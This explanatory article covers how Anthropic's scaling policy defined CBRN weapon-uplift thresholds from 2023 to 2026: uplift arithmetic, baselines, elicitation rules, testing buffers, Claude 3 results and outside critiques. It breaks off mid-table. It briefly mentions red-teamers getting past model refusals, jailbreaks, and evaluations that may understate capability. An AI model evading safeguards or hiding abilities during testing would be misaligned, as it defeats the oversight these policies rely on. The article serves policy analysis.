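# Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

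## What a capability threshold does in Anthropic's policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public document in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, sets out how it will manage the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy covers several dangers, including AI systems that sabotage the work people give them or greatly speed up AI research. Since the first version, it has also covered the danger that someone will use a model to help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon capable of killing very large numbers of people.

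For each danger, Anthropic sets a Capability Threshold, a level of ability named in advance and tied to stronger protections. The wording of a threshold matters because two equally capable models can face different requirements if Anthropic judges them under different definitions.

Anthropic (2026) described the RSP as a voluntary framework when it announced version 3.0, and the company writes and amends the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. Anthropic (2023) mentioned both the board's approval and the consultation when it announced version 1.0, and both remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The chief executive and the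 Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewers assess whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

### When to upgrade, and to what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, states the rule most clearly. If a model reaches a Capability Threshold, Anthropic must have the matching Required Safeguards in place before it deploys that model or trains stronger ones. The threshold determines when Anthropic must upgrade its protections to the level set by the Required Safeguards.

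The protections come in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. When version 2.2 took effect, ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model. A model that reached CBRN-3, the lower of the two weapons thresholds, would need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, which it had not yet written, for a model that reached CBRN-4.

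Anthropic first runs a quick check on whether a model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. It looks for either a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation spent on training with improvements in algorithms, or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and prompting methods. If either applies, Anthropic carries out a comprehensive assessment and writes up the findings in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 to continue to apply. If they cannot conclude that it is, Anthropic has to move to ASL-3 and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not also need ASL-4.

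If a model needed protections that were not ready, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers or handing a subject over to a weaker model. If those were not enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It also had to hold off training any model of comparable or greater ability until the ASL-3 security measures were working. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely. In a footnote, it said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government for regulation.

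Since the 2026 rewrite, crossing a threshold no longer has the automatic consequences it had under version 2.2, though the thresholds still mark the points where Anthropic thinks a model calls for stronger measures. Anthropic now lists, for each threshold, what it plans to do as a company and what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to meeting the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that pausing while other developers continue may leave the world less safe.

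### The two tiers of protection

Each tier has a deployment standard, against misuse by people who have access to the model, and a security standard, against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without Anthropic's filters. The ASL-2 deployment standard requires Anthropic to publish documentation, enforce a usage policy, train the model to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse automatically, and reward people who report universal jailbreaks (techniques that get past a model's refusals across many kinds of request). ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. Under ASL-3, Anthropic has to show that its deployed models withstand persistent attempts at misuse, with several layers of defence so that one layer may stop an attempt that gets past another. In October 2024 Anthropic sketched four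 such layers: access rules that depend on the customer, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring, and procedures for finding and patching jailbreaks. Anthropic noted that a developer that releases its weights to the public might never meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, because fine-tuning removes safeguards too easily.

ASL-3 security has to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It does not have to stop a state that targets Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable means. Anthropic justified leaving them out by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The attackers a safeguard must stop therefore correspond to the people a threshold describes. CBRN-3 concerns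 people with basic technical training, and the matching protections are built for non-state adversaries. If a model could also help a state weapons program, the justification for leaving states out would no longer hold, so Anthropic needs to know whether a model has reached CBRN-4 even after upgrading to ASL-3.

### Measuring uplift

All the weapons thresholds depend in some way on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Suppose volunteers with search engines and textbooks write plans for a difficult technical project, and experts give the plans an average score of 20%. A similar group that also has an AI model averages 50%. The uplift is 50 divided by 20, or 2.5 times.

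That figure depends on the experiment as much as on the model. The table holds the model constant and changes one feature of the test at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Score without the model | Score with the model | Uplift | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with search engines write a plan | 20% | 50% | 2.5 times | 30 |
| Different people: specialists write the plan | 60% | 66% | 1.1 times | 6 |
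| Different baseline: the comparison group also has an older AI model | 40% | 50% | 1.25 times | 10 |
| Easier task: novices answer a multiple-choice quiz | 70% | 84% | 1.2 times | 14 |
| Harder task: novices produce a plan with no serious error | 2% | 8% | 4 times | 6 |

Someone could correctly cite the last row to call this model dangerous or the second to call it harmless. A threshold that refers only to a "substantial" increase in risk leaves that choice to whoever designs the test. Specifying the people, the baseline and the task settles much of it beforehand, but the threshold must also define how much uplift is too much. Anthropic has mostly used adverbs for that, such as "significantly" and "substantially".

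Uplift ratios also have a ceiling. No score can exceed 100%, so the largest possible ratio is 100 divided by the comparison group's percentage score. Novices who start at 20% can improve at most fivefold, and specialists who start at 60% can improve by a factor of at most 1.67, however good the model is. A limit of, say, threefold uplift could therefore never be reached in a test where the comparison group does well, and a low ratio from such a test is weak evidence of safety.

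Another problem with the baseline is that a developer who updates it with each release could keep finding small uplifts while the total uplift grew large. For example, if novices with search engines score 20%, and each new generation of models multiplies its users' scores by 1.3, the scores rise to 26%, 34%, 44% and 57%. The fourth model's users then score only 1.3 times as high as users of the third, but almost 2.9 times as high as novices with search engines.

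Anthropic's definitions avoid this by not using the previous model as the baseline. In 2023 Anthropic compared models with search engines and textbooks, and in version 2.2 of its policy it specified 2023-level online resources. It added that the comparison "is hard to make in practice" and was meant to measure risk relative to the world in 2023. A tester in 2025 cannot give volunteers the internet of 2023, and has to keep the comparison group away from newer AI tools that many of them use every day. Version 3.4 keeps the date but allows older AI in the comparison. For novel weapons, its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date clarifies what the tests should estimate, but it does not establish how much risk one more model adds when other companies already offer similar ones.

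### Why the policy asks for ruling out

Uplift tests often give unclear results, so a policy needs a rule for that case. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's staff have to show that a model is below the threshold. If they cannot, the company acts as though the model has passed it, rather than waiting for proof that the model is dangerous before strengthening its protections.

There are good reasons to add protections before a model is proven dangerous. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to build a weapon with a model's help, so all the evidence comes from substitutes such as quizzes, written plans and harmless laboratory work. Proof might come only from an attack. Leaving off protections that a model needs is also a worse mistake than adding ones it doesn't need. Unnecessary protections lose Anthropic money and lead to refusals for some legitimate users, but missing ones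 could lead to enormous harm, and the company cannot recover a model's weights once someone has stolen them.

A low test score can also mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has, rather than that the model lacks it. Bringing out a model's abilities is called elicitation. Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to test models without the safety training that makes them refuse, since an attacker might get around the refusals, and to consider what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, expert prompting or software tools. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking many answers and keeping the best one) and chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to reason step by step). It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, but such omissions can only lower scores,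 and developers hope for low scores on these tests.

Good elicitation is one of four things version 2.2 requires before Anthropic can rule out a threshold. Staff must also identify the most likely and serious ways someone could cause harm with the model, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and informally estimate how likely further training and elicitation are to raise its scores before the next round of testing. The forecast matters because a model can improve after its release, as customers fine-tune it and people find better ways to prompt it. Anthropic therefore has to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold even with reasonably expected improvements.

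Under this rule, a model counts as above a threshold unless it has been shown to be below it. Anthropic anticipated that there might be a substantial period in which its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out that they had reached it. Anthropic can therefore announce ASL-3 protections for a model that it believes is probably below the threshold.

The weakness of the rule is that Anthropic judges for itself when its evidence is good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a different threshold, for the automation of AI research. In the same statement, the company conceded that confidently ruling that threshold out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.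 As models get closer to a threshold, the rule depends more on the company's willingness to find its own evidence insufficient. The precise wording of the threshold is one of the few things outsiders can hold the company to.

### The versions of the policy

Anthropic keeps a public list of the policy's versions and their effective dates. Five of the nine are from 2026, and most of the later revisions did not change the weapons thresholds.

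| Version | Effective date | What happened to the weapons thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Broad trigger for catastrophic misuse |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New threshold written around people with basic technical training |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | That threshold becomes CBRN-3; CBRN-4, for state programs, is new |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No change; narrower ASL-3 security requirements on insiders |
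| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons replace CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No change; clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change; more powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No change; new wording for the threshold on AI research |

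Version 3.4 was still the latest on Anthropic's list on 13 November 2026, but another revision may follow. Earlier that month, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. The article, which relays a TechCrunch story about Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, did not mention the weapons thresholds.

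## 2023 to 2024: the broad misuse trigger in version 1.0

Before it wrote version 1.0, Anthropic spent six months studying how much its models could help someone misuse biology. Leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours working with the company to red-team a model, deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. They used a private interface without the monitoring that covers public products and learned how to get past the model's refusals. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gives only the general findings because the company considered the details too sensitive to publish.

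The model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. It did so rarely in most of the areas the experts studied but often in others, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without protections could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone, and could let that person do things they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were probably small in July 2023 but growing fairly fast, and that serious risks might arrive within two to three years. It also found that automatic filters and changes to training could reduce the danger. Anthropic said it wanted to measure repeatedly, as models improved, how much they speed up progress towards harm compared with a search engine. Two months later, it built a similar comparison into its policy.

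### What counted as dangerous misuse

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would treat a model as ASL-3 if it met either of two conditions. The first was that the model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The second, which covered misuse, was that access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". Anthropic said this could happen by spreading capabilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack.

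Any one of the three routes was enough, and Anthropic did not explain them further. On an ordinary reading, a model proliferates a capability when it lets more people do what only a few specialists could do before. It lowers costs when people who could already carry out an attack need less time, money or help. It enables a new method when it makes possible an attack that nobody could carry out before.

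The three routes involve different people, though, and Anthropic did not specify their level of skill. Proliferation mostly concerns novices, while a new method of attack would probably come from experts. A tester could have recruited either group and claimed to be applying the definition, even though the same model can give novices a large uplift and specialists almost none. Anthropic also set no limit on the attackers' time or money. It did not name a class of weapon, since the misuse condition covered cyberattacks as well as CBRN weapons. It called the required increase in risk "substantial" in the definition and "significant" in the definition's heading, but gave no number for either.

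Anthropic defined a catastrophe more exactly. The harm had to be direct and on a large scale, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic added that the worst cases could go far beyond that. The policy did not cover slower social harms in which AI plays an indirect part. It also did not cover smaller attacks, such as a poisoning that killed fifty people, however much a model had helped the poisoner.

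The definition also measured the increase in risk against "today's baseline level of risk", which included, for example, the risk from access to search engines and textbooks. In a footnote, Anthropic allowed for this baseline to change. If defences against biological attacks improved, or dangerous information became easier to find, a model that had needed ASL-3 protections might later need only ASL-2. However, Anthropic would not count information that had become available through other companies' language models. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and argued that a catastrophic risk from other models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

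Suppose three companies each release a model that doubles novices' scores on some task compared with search engines. If each company could include the other two models in its baseline, all three could report almost no uplift. The footnote prevents this, so each model counts as doubling the scores. The date of the comparison was somewhat unclear, because "today's" suggests a fixed point in 2023 while the rest of the footnote lets the baseline move. Anthropic later fixed the baseline at 2023.

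Anthropic expected AI to first raise the risk from non-state attackers, such as hackers, terrorists and industrial spies. It left states, and about ten groups with similar resources, to higher safety levels. This forecast narrowed the range of attackers only a little, because non-state attackers include both lone amateurs and well-funded terrorist organisations with trained scientists.

### The 1% rule

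A model could meet the misuse condition before anyone had drawn out the dangerous ability. Anthropic counted an ability as present if someone could draw it out with further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. This work could include fine-tuning, better prompts, and software that lets the model use tools or carry out a task in steps. For a hypothetical model that cost $100 million to train, testers had to consider what less than $1 million of further work could add.

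Anthropic chose this approach because someone might steal a model and fine-tune it. The company believed that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of the training cost, so a model's refusals did not affect whether it counted as ASL-3. A model also counted as ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of its training, including before safety training began. Anthropic considered refusals only later, when deciding whether it could safely offer the model to customers.

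In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post about applying version 1.0, Anthropic noted that trying extremely hard to draw out a dangerous ability shades into training the model to have it. With enough money, a tester could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one and learn nothing about the original. There is no obvious natural boundary between the two, so the rule set one at 1% of the model's training cost, which limits the test to abilities that can be drawn out cheaply. However, this limit depends on the model's cost, not on what an attacker could afford. A model that cost ten times as much to train would have a testing budget ten times as large, even if attackers had no more money.

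### Turning the definition into tests

In an appendix called "ASL-3 Evaluations for Misuse Risks", Anthropic described how it would get from this broad definition to something it could measure. It planned to work through three steps for each field of concern:

1. **Threat models.** Decide who might attempt what kind of attack, with what goals, methods and targets, and estimate how likely and how harmful each attack would be. Then consider how far AI models affect it.
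2. **Capabilities.** Identify the improvements in ability, of a kind that a model could plausibly provide, that would raise the risk of that attack past an unacceptable level. This requires a clear baseline and a definition of a significant increase.
3. **Evaluations.** Find measurable signs that a model provides such an ability, or will provide it with further scaling, and test for them.

Details missing from the definition, such as the attacker, the type of attack and the size of the increase, therefore appear in the appendix as work still to do. Anthropic started with biology, and planned a written report and a series of workshops with biosecurity experts. It did not publish its first results, but intended to share what it safely could with others, such as companies facing similar decisions. It also warned of "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the process,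 including which threats to consider and what increase in risk would matter.

The appendix describes a dangerous model as one that would give information or support with enough "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency" to significantly enable catastrophic misuse. The list includes frequency because, as the red-teaming had shown, causing harm often requires putting together many correct pieces of information. If a project needs 20 correct answers and the person asking cannot recognise a wrong one, a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 20 right in only about 12% of attempts. At 99% accuracy, the figure is about 82%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore matter more than a model's first alarming answer. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 partly because the hard-to-find information it gave was too unreliable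 to be of much use.

Anthropic published no tasks or passing score for misuse, but for self-replication it published five sample tasks with scoring instructions. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the warning level if it passed at least half of the tasks. An outsider could have built those tests and checked the result.

Version 1.0 addressed the skill of test subjects in its rules for releasing an ASL-3 model. Before release, world-class experts would have to try for at least many dozens of hours on each topic to get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards on, and fail. Anthropic suggested it might add controlled experiments in which people about as skilled as real attackers would work with or without the model. But those experiments would test the safeguards of a model Anthropic had already classed as ASL-3.

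### The sixfold buffer

Models improve during training and thorough testing takes time, so a model could become dangerous between one test and the next. Anthropic dealt with this by testing at fixed intervals and designing the tests to trigger before a model became dangerous.

Anthropic measured the intervals between tests in effective compute, which counts both extra computation and better training methods. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, a model trained with 100 units of computation has an effective compute of 200. Anthropic estimated effective compute from a model's performance, such as how well it predicted text it had not seen before. The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

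The tests were meant to trigger at the ability level a model reaches with one-sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous. This buffer had to be larger than the interval between checks. Suppose, in invented units, that models become dangerous at 600 units, so the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model is just under 100 units at one check and continues training until the next. If its effective compute could grow more than sixfold in that time, it could become dangerous before the next check.

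| Buffer | Tests trigger at | Last check without a trigger | Next check | Position at the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 100 | just under 100 | just under 400 | Danger is still 1.5 times away |
| 4 times | 150 | just under 150 | just under 600 | Almost at the dangerous level |
| 3 times | 200 | just under 200 | just under 800 | Already past the dangerous level |

With a sixfold buffer, the tests flag a model before it reaches the capability threshold. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue while staff ran the tests.

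If a test triggered and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and carry on. If they were not ready, it would stop training and investigate. If staff concluded that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic had to design new tests and revise the public policy before it resumed. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training had to wait for the security measures. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

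Applying this simple arithmetic required knowledge that nobody had. To give a test a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, a developer has to know how people would score with a dangerous model, which does not yet exist, and with a model that has one-sixth of its effective compute. These scores are easier to estimate if abilities improve smoothly as models grow, and very hard to estimate if a model suddenly gains an ability that its smaller predecessors lacked entirely.

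### Testing Claude 3

The Claude 3 models, which Anthropic released in March 2024, were its first full test of the process. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, staff tested a version of the largest model, Claude 3 Opus, that refused fewer requests than the public one. They improved their methods over several rounds. The tests covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

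Anthropic had decided beforehand what would count as an early warning in biology. Its experts had told it that a strict pass mark for ASL-3 was difficult to define with confidence, so it set a deliberately low bar. Crossing that bar would lead to discussions with experts and a close reading of the model's answers, after which Anthropic would decide whether the model was dangerous or the bar was too low. Either of two results would be enough:

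- People below expert level answered advanced questions relevant to bioweapons with more than a 25% increase in accuracy when they used the model, compared with people using Google alone.
- The model itself did 25% better than Claude 2.1, its predecessor, on one of two sets of biology questions.

Opus triggered neither. In the trial with people, the group using the model without safeguards finished faster than the Google group and showed what Anthropic believed was a minor uplift in accuracy. The group using it with safeguards did no better than the Google group on either measure. In the automated tests, Opus beat Claude 2.1 on a new set of multiple-choice questions, but by less than the 25% that would have triggered a review. It did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental questions about biological design, so Anthropic suspected it had not drawn out everything the model could do. Results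 were also mixed on four public sets of medical and biological questions, where Opus gained up to about 10% on some and did worse on two.

Anthropic classed all the Claude 3 models as ASL-2, and its outside experts agreed that Opus had not met the biological thresholds. The company added that the results "do not comprehensively rule out risk". The conclusion about Opus was probably sound, since the uplift was small even without safeguards, but the testers had to decide much for themselves.

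An increase of "25%" can mean two things. If people using Google get 40% of the questions right, a relative increase of 25% takes the score to 50%, while an increase of 25 percentage points takes it to 65%. Anthropic did not say which it meant. It also did not publish the scores or the number of participants, so readers cannot tell how close the result came to the limit or how much of it could be chance. Two months later, Anthropic stressed that such trials need enough participants and careful statistics to be informative.

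Both thresholds were also based on accuracy rather than speed, although people had become faster too. In version 1.0, Anthropic had listed lower costs as one way a model could increase risk, and an attacker's costs include time. A model that halved the time needed without changing accuracy would not have triggered a review.

The comparison with Claude 2.1 had a different weakness. It measured progress since Anthropic's previous model, while the policy's baseline was resources like search engines, so a series of smaller gains could add up without triggering it. The trial against Google provided some protection against that, and in any case Anthropic described its thresholds as a first attempt. In May 2024 it defended fixing them in advance, arguing that clear commitments make it harder to relax standards under pressure to release a product, but accepted that the thresholds might therefore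 be "somewhat crude or arbitrary."

Anthropic's published thresholds did not include a link between a 25% gain and a sixfold difference in effective compute. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain, which it did not name, to establish the buffer. It explained that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. That is less reassuring given its statement in May that each new generation has "emergent capabilities", which make future models unusually hard to anticipate. Anthropic also disclosed that it had completed its latest round of tests three days late.

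Later that month, Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that it did better than earlier models in tests of CBRN knowledge and skills. The tests included automated questions, red-teaming and an assessment of how much the model helped non-experts. British and American government institutes also tested the model before its release. Anthropic judged that the model did not need ASL-3 protections, but gave no CBRN scores or threshold to compare them with.

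### How much risk was too much

Anthropic said even less about ASL-4. It promised to define the level before training any ASL-3 model, and in the meantime offered what it called an early guess. A model might reach ASL-4 on misuse once AI became the biggest threat to national security in a major field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, rather than only a significant contributor, as at ASL-3. Security professionals talking about cybersecurity, for instance, would then mainly mean attacks that used AI. Anthropic also suggested a related test of whether releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.

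This guess is about AI's share of the total danger. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy objected to that approach in *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which compared version 1.0 with the British government's guidance for AI companies. They praised the policy as a "compelling and brave first step", and particularly liked the commitment to pause if protections were not ready. But they found the misuse thresholds too vague to verify, since experts could easily disagree about what a "significant" increase was. They also thought Anthropic was probably willing to tolerate more risk than other dangerous industries do.

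Their argument about tolerance starts from a survey of regulators' limits on how often accidents can kill 1,000 people or more. The limits ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. They also cited an estimate from 2017 that put the chance of a bioweapons disaster of that size, without any help from AI, at more than 1% a year. To become the primary source of biological risk, AI would have to contribute at least as much as everything else. So a model would reach ASL-4 only when the risk from AI was about 100 times the most lenient limit in the survey.

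A similar calculation suggests that the ASL-3 threshold was also high by those standards. If the existing risk is 1% a year, a model that raises it to 1.01% adds one event in 10,000 years, which already equals the most lenient limit. Few people would call that a substantial increase.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues also argued that a threshold based on AI's share would move for reasons unrelated to AI. If advances in biotechnology raised the ordinary risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% before ASL-4 applied. If better defences reduced the ordinary risk, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous. Because estimates of the ordinary risk vary so much, an unscrupulous company could choose whichever suited it. This objection applies most clearly to the ASL-4 guess. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic meant the ASL-3 threshold as a proportional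 or an absolute increase.

They tentatively proposed that companies set the ASL-4 threshold within the range of maximum risk limits used in other industries, and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. If ASL-4 began at one catastrophe in 10,000 years, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million years. The risk would be measured before any safeguards were applied.

An absolute limit like this would clearly define the acceptable risk, but it would be extremely hard to apply. If the existing risk is 1% a year, one extra catastrophe in a million years raises it by one part in 10,000, which no trial with volunteers could detect. Trials measure how well people perform, and turning their scores into a yearly probability also requires estimates of how many people want to carry out an attack and how often they would fail for other reasons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledged that very low probabilities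 are hard to measure. They recommended using qualitative thresholds as well, and thought a government or industry body should eventually set the standard.

In version 1.0, Anthropic explained that it had left so much undefined because the highest biosafety levels cover existing germs, whereas the higher AI Safety Levels concerned systems that nobody had built. Definitions written too early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", so the company planned to define one level at a time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* similarly says that the company had been trying to prepare for risks that did not yet exist, at a time when language models were essentially chat interfaces.

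This is a good reason for offering only a guess about ASL-4, but a weaker one for leaving ASL-3 vague, since Anthropic had said it would define ASL-3 immediately and thought it might become relevant within a year or two. By May 2024, Anthropic agreed that parts of the original policy were ambiguous and was working on a new version. Version 1.0 had required a response only once a test triggered, but Anthropic now planned to identify specific "Red Line Capabilities" that would be too dangerous under ASL-2, and to show that each model lacked them or else act as though the model had them.

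## October 2024: a threshold written around people with basic technical training

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It replaced the broad trigger for catastrophic misuse with a threshold for CBRN weapons alone. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of such a background. A model that reaches the threshold requires both the ASL-3 deployment standard and the ASL-3 security standard.

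Anthropic focused on these people because there are so many of them. It argued that a model with this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. To use invented numbers, if 10,000 specialists can build a certain weapon and one person in a million would want to use it, probably none of the specialists would. If a model gives the same ability to 50 million graduates, about 50 of them would want to use it.

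The misuse trigger in version 1.0 had also covered cyberattacks, but they no longer had a threshold. Anthropic moved them to a list of abilities it would keep investigating. It did not yet know what level of ability should require stronger protections, and thought the same skills might help defenders enough to make such protections unnecessary.

### Two wordings of one threshold

Anthropic defined the weapons threshold twice in version 2.0, once in the main table of thresholds and once in an appendix.

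| Element | Main table | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of help | "significantly help" | "significantly assist" |
| People | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees | Individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds |
| Task | "create/obtain and deploy" | "obtaining, producing, or deploying" |
| Weapons | CBRN | CBRN |
| Comparison | None given | Full access to the model against "2023-level online resources" |
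| Attackers' means | None given | Funding, up to one year, no initial specialised expertise |

Most of the differences only add detail, but the difference in the task changes which models reach the threshold. A model might greatly help novices obtain a weapon that somebody else has made, but not help them produce or deploy one. Under the appendix, that model reaches the threshold because help with obtaining a weapon is enough, so Anthropic would have to adopt ASL-3 protections. Under a strict reading of the main table, it doesn't reach the threshold because it does not help with deployment, and Anthropic could keep ASL-2.

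A looser reading of the main table could avoid the conflict. If novices could deploy the weapon without help, a model that enables them to obtain it removes their only obstacle, and so helps them with the whole project. But if deployment is also difficult, the two wordings still conflict. Both have drawbacks, since the "and" in the main table could exclude a model that solves the hardest part for people who might manage the rest some other way, while the "or" in the appendix would include a model that helps people deploy a weapon they cannot get.

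Anthropic described the main table as a summary and the appendix as the full version, which suggests that the appendix should take priority. Its general rule was to follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, and to try to clarify the text in the next update.

### Who counts as an attacker

The attackers in the appendix start without specialised expertise, but they have up to a year to acquire some. The comparison is therefore between what people could achieve after a year of study and practice with the model and without it. A quiz that novices complete in an afternoon measures something much narrower. Anthropic did not say how much funding the attackers have or how many people make up a "group".

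The definition leaves out people with more training. A model that gave trained virologists a large advantage but did little for novices would be below the threshold, even if the virologists belonged to a terrorist organisation. Version 1.0 had, in principle, covered non-state attackers at every level of skill. No higher threshold covered skilled attackers in October 2024 either, because Anthropic was still working out which abilities should require ASL-4.

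The new threshold was broader in another respect than the old trigger, which covered only catastrophes. The weapons threshold in version 2.0 has no minimum scale of harm, although Anthropic said the policy as a whole was about catastrophic risks. Read literally, the threshold includes help with a crude chemical device that could kill only a few people.

### No number, and a confidential list

Version 2.0 gave no number for how much help was too much, only the word "significantly", and Anthropic said in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it kept a list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to adopt stronger protections. It considered the list too sensitive to publish, but planned to keep it updated and share it with organisations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

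Secrecy is justified because a list of the abilities that would help a novice most would also show an attacker which obstacles to overcome. However, it prevents outsiders from seeing an important part of how Anthropic interprets the threshold. If the company removed an item from the list, the public would not know whether experts had decided that it mattered less than they had thought or whether a new model had acquired the ability. The organisations that received the list could notice the change, but the policy gave them no power to object.

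### A baseline fixed in 2023

The appendix in version 2.0 replaced the movable baseline of version 1.0 with the online resources available in 2023. If someone published a dangerous technical guide in 2025, a model that gave novices the same information would still count as helping them, because they could not have found the guide in 2023. The fixed date also rules out comparisons with Anthropic's previous model or a competitor's.

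The date does not settle whether the online resources of 2023 include that year's chatbots. When Anthropic announced version 1.0, it referred to "non-AI baselines" such as search engines and textbooks, but the phrase in version 2.0 does not exclude AI. Suppose novices score 20% with search engines, 25% with search engines and a 2023 chatbot, and 60% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 3 times without the old chatbot in the baseline and 2.4 times with it. In one test in early 2025, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. The new model in this example would be within that limit only if the baseline included the old chatbot.

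### From preset tests to an affirmative case

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the preset triggers of version 1.0 with a rule that it must treat a model as above the threshold unless staff can make an affirmative case that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic took inspiration from safety cases, the structured arguments that companies in industries such as nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough to operate.

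The four parts of the case, which Anthropic kept in version 2.2, are threat models, evaluations, elicitation and forecasting. A threat model combines a type of attacker, a way of carrying out an attack, the obstacles an AI model might remove and the harm that would follow. Staff have to argue convincingly that they have not left out any combination that carries substantial risk, which is hard because nobody can list every possible attack.

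Staff must explain the model's evaluation results and check that a low score reflects its abilities and not a fault in the test. For example, a model could fail because the grading software rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. If outside organisations have tested the model or a similar one, Anthropic must take their findings into account.

When eliciting a model's capabilities, testers have to match the efforts of a realistic attacker. This replaces the old 1% rule, which tied testing effort to the model's cost. The new standard is harder to check because Anthropic has to judge what a realistic attacker could do.

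For the forecast, staff had to show only that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" methods of improving a finished model. Anthropic defined these as methods that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. It allowed some margin in case someone stole the model and improved it in the months after testing, but no longer required a sixfold buffer.

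The table compares the two versions using four findings that staff might make about a hypothetical model. It shows what would follow from each finding if that finding were the only cause for concern.

| Finding | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices improve by 20%, below a preset trigger of 25%, but staff suspect that they have not drawn out the model's full ability | No test has triggered, so ASL-2 continues | Staff cannot make the case, so ASL-3 applies |
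| Novices improve by 30%, above the trigger, but all their plans contain errors that would make them fail | Anthropic has to respond, or change the test and revise the public policy | Staff may still be able to make the case for ASL-2 |
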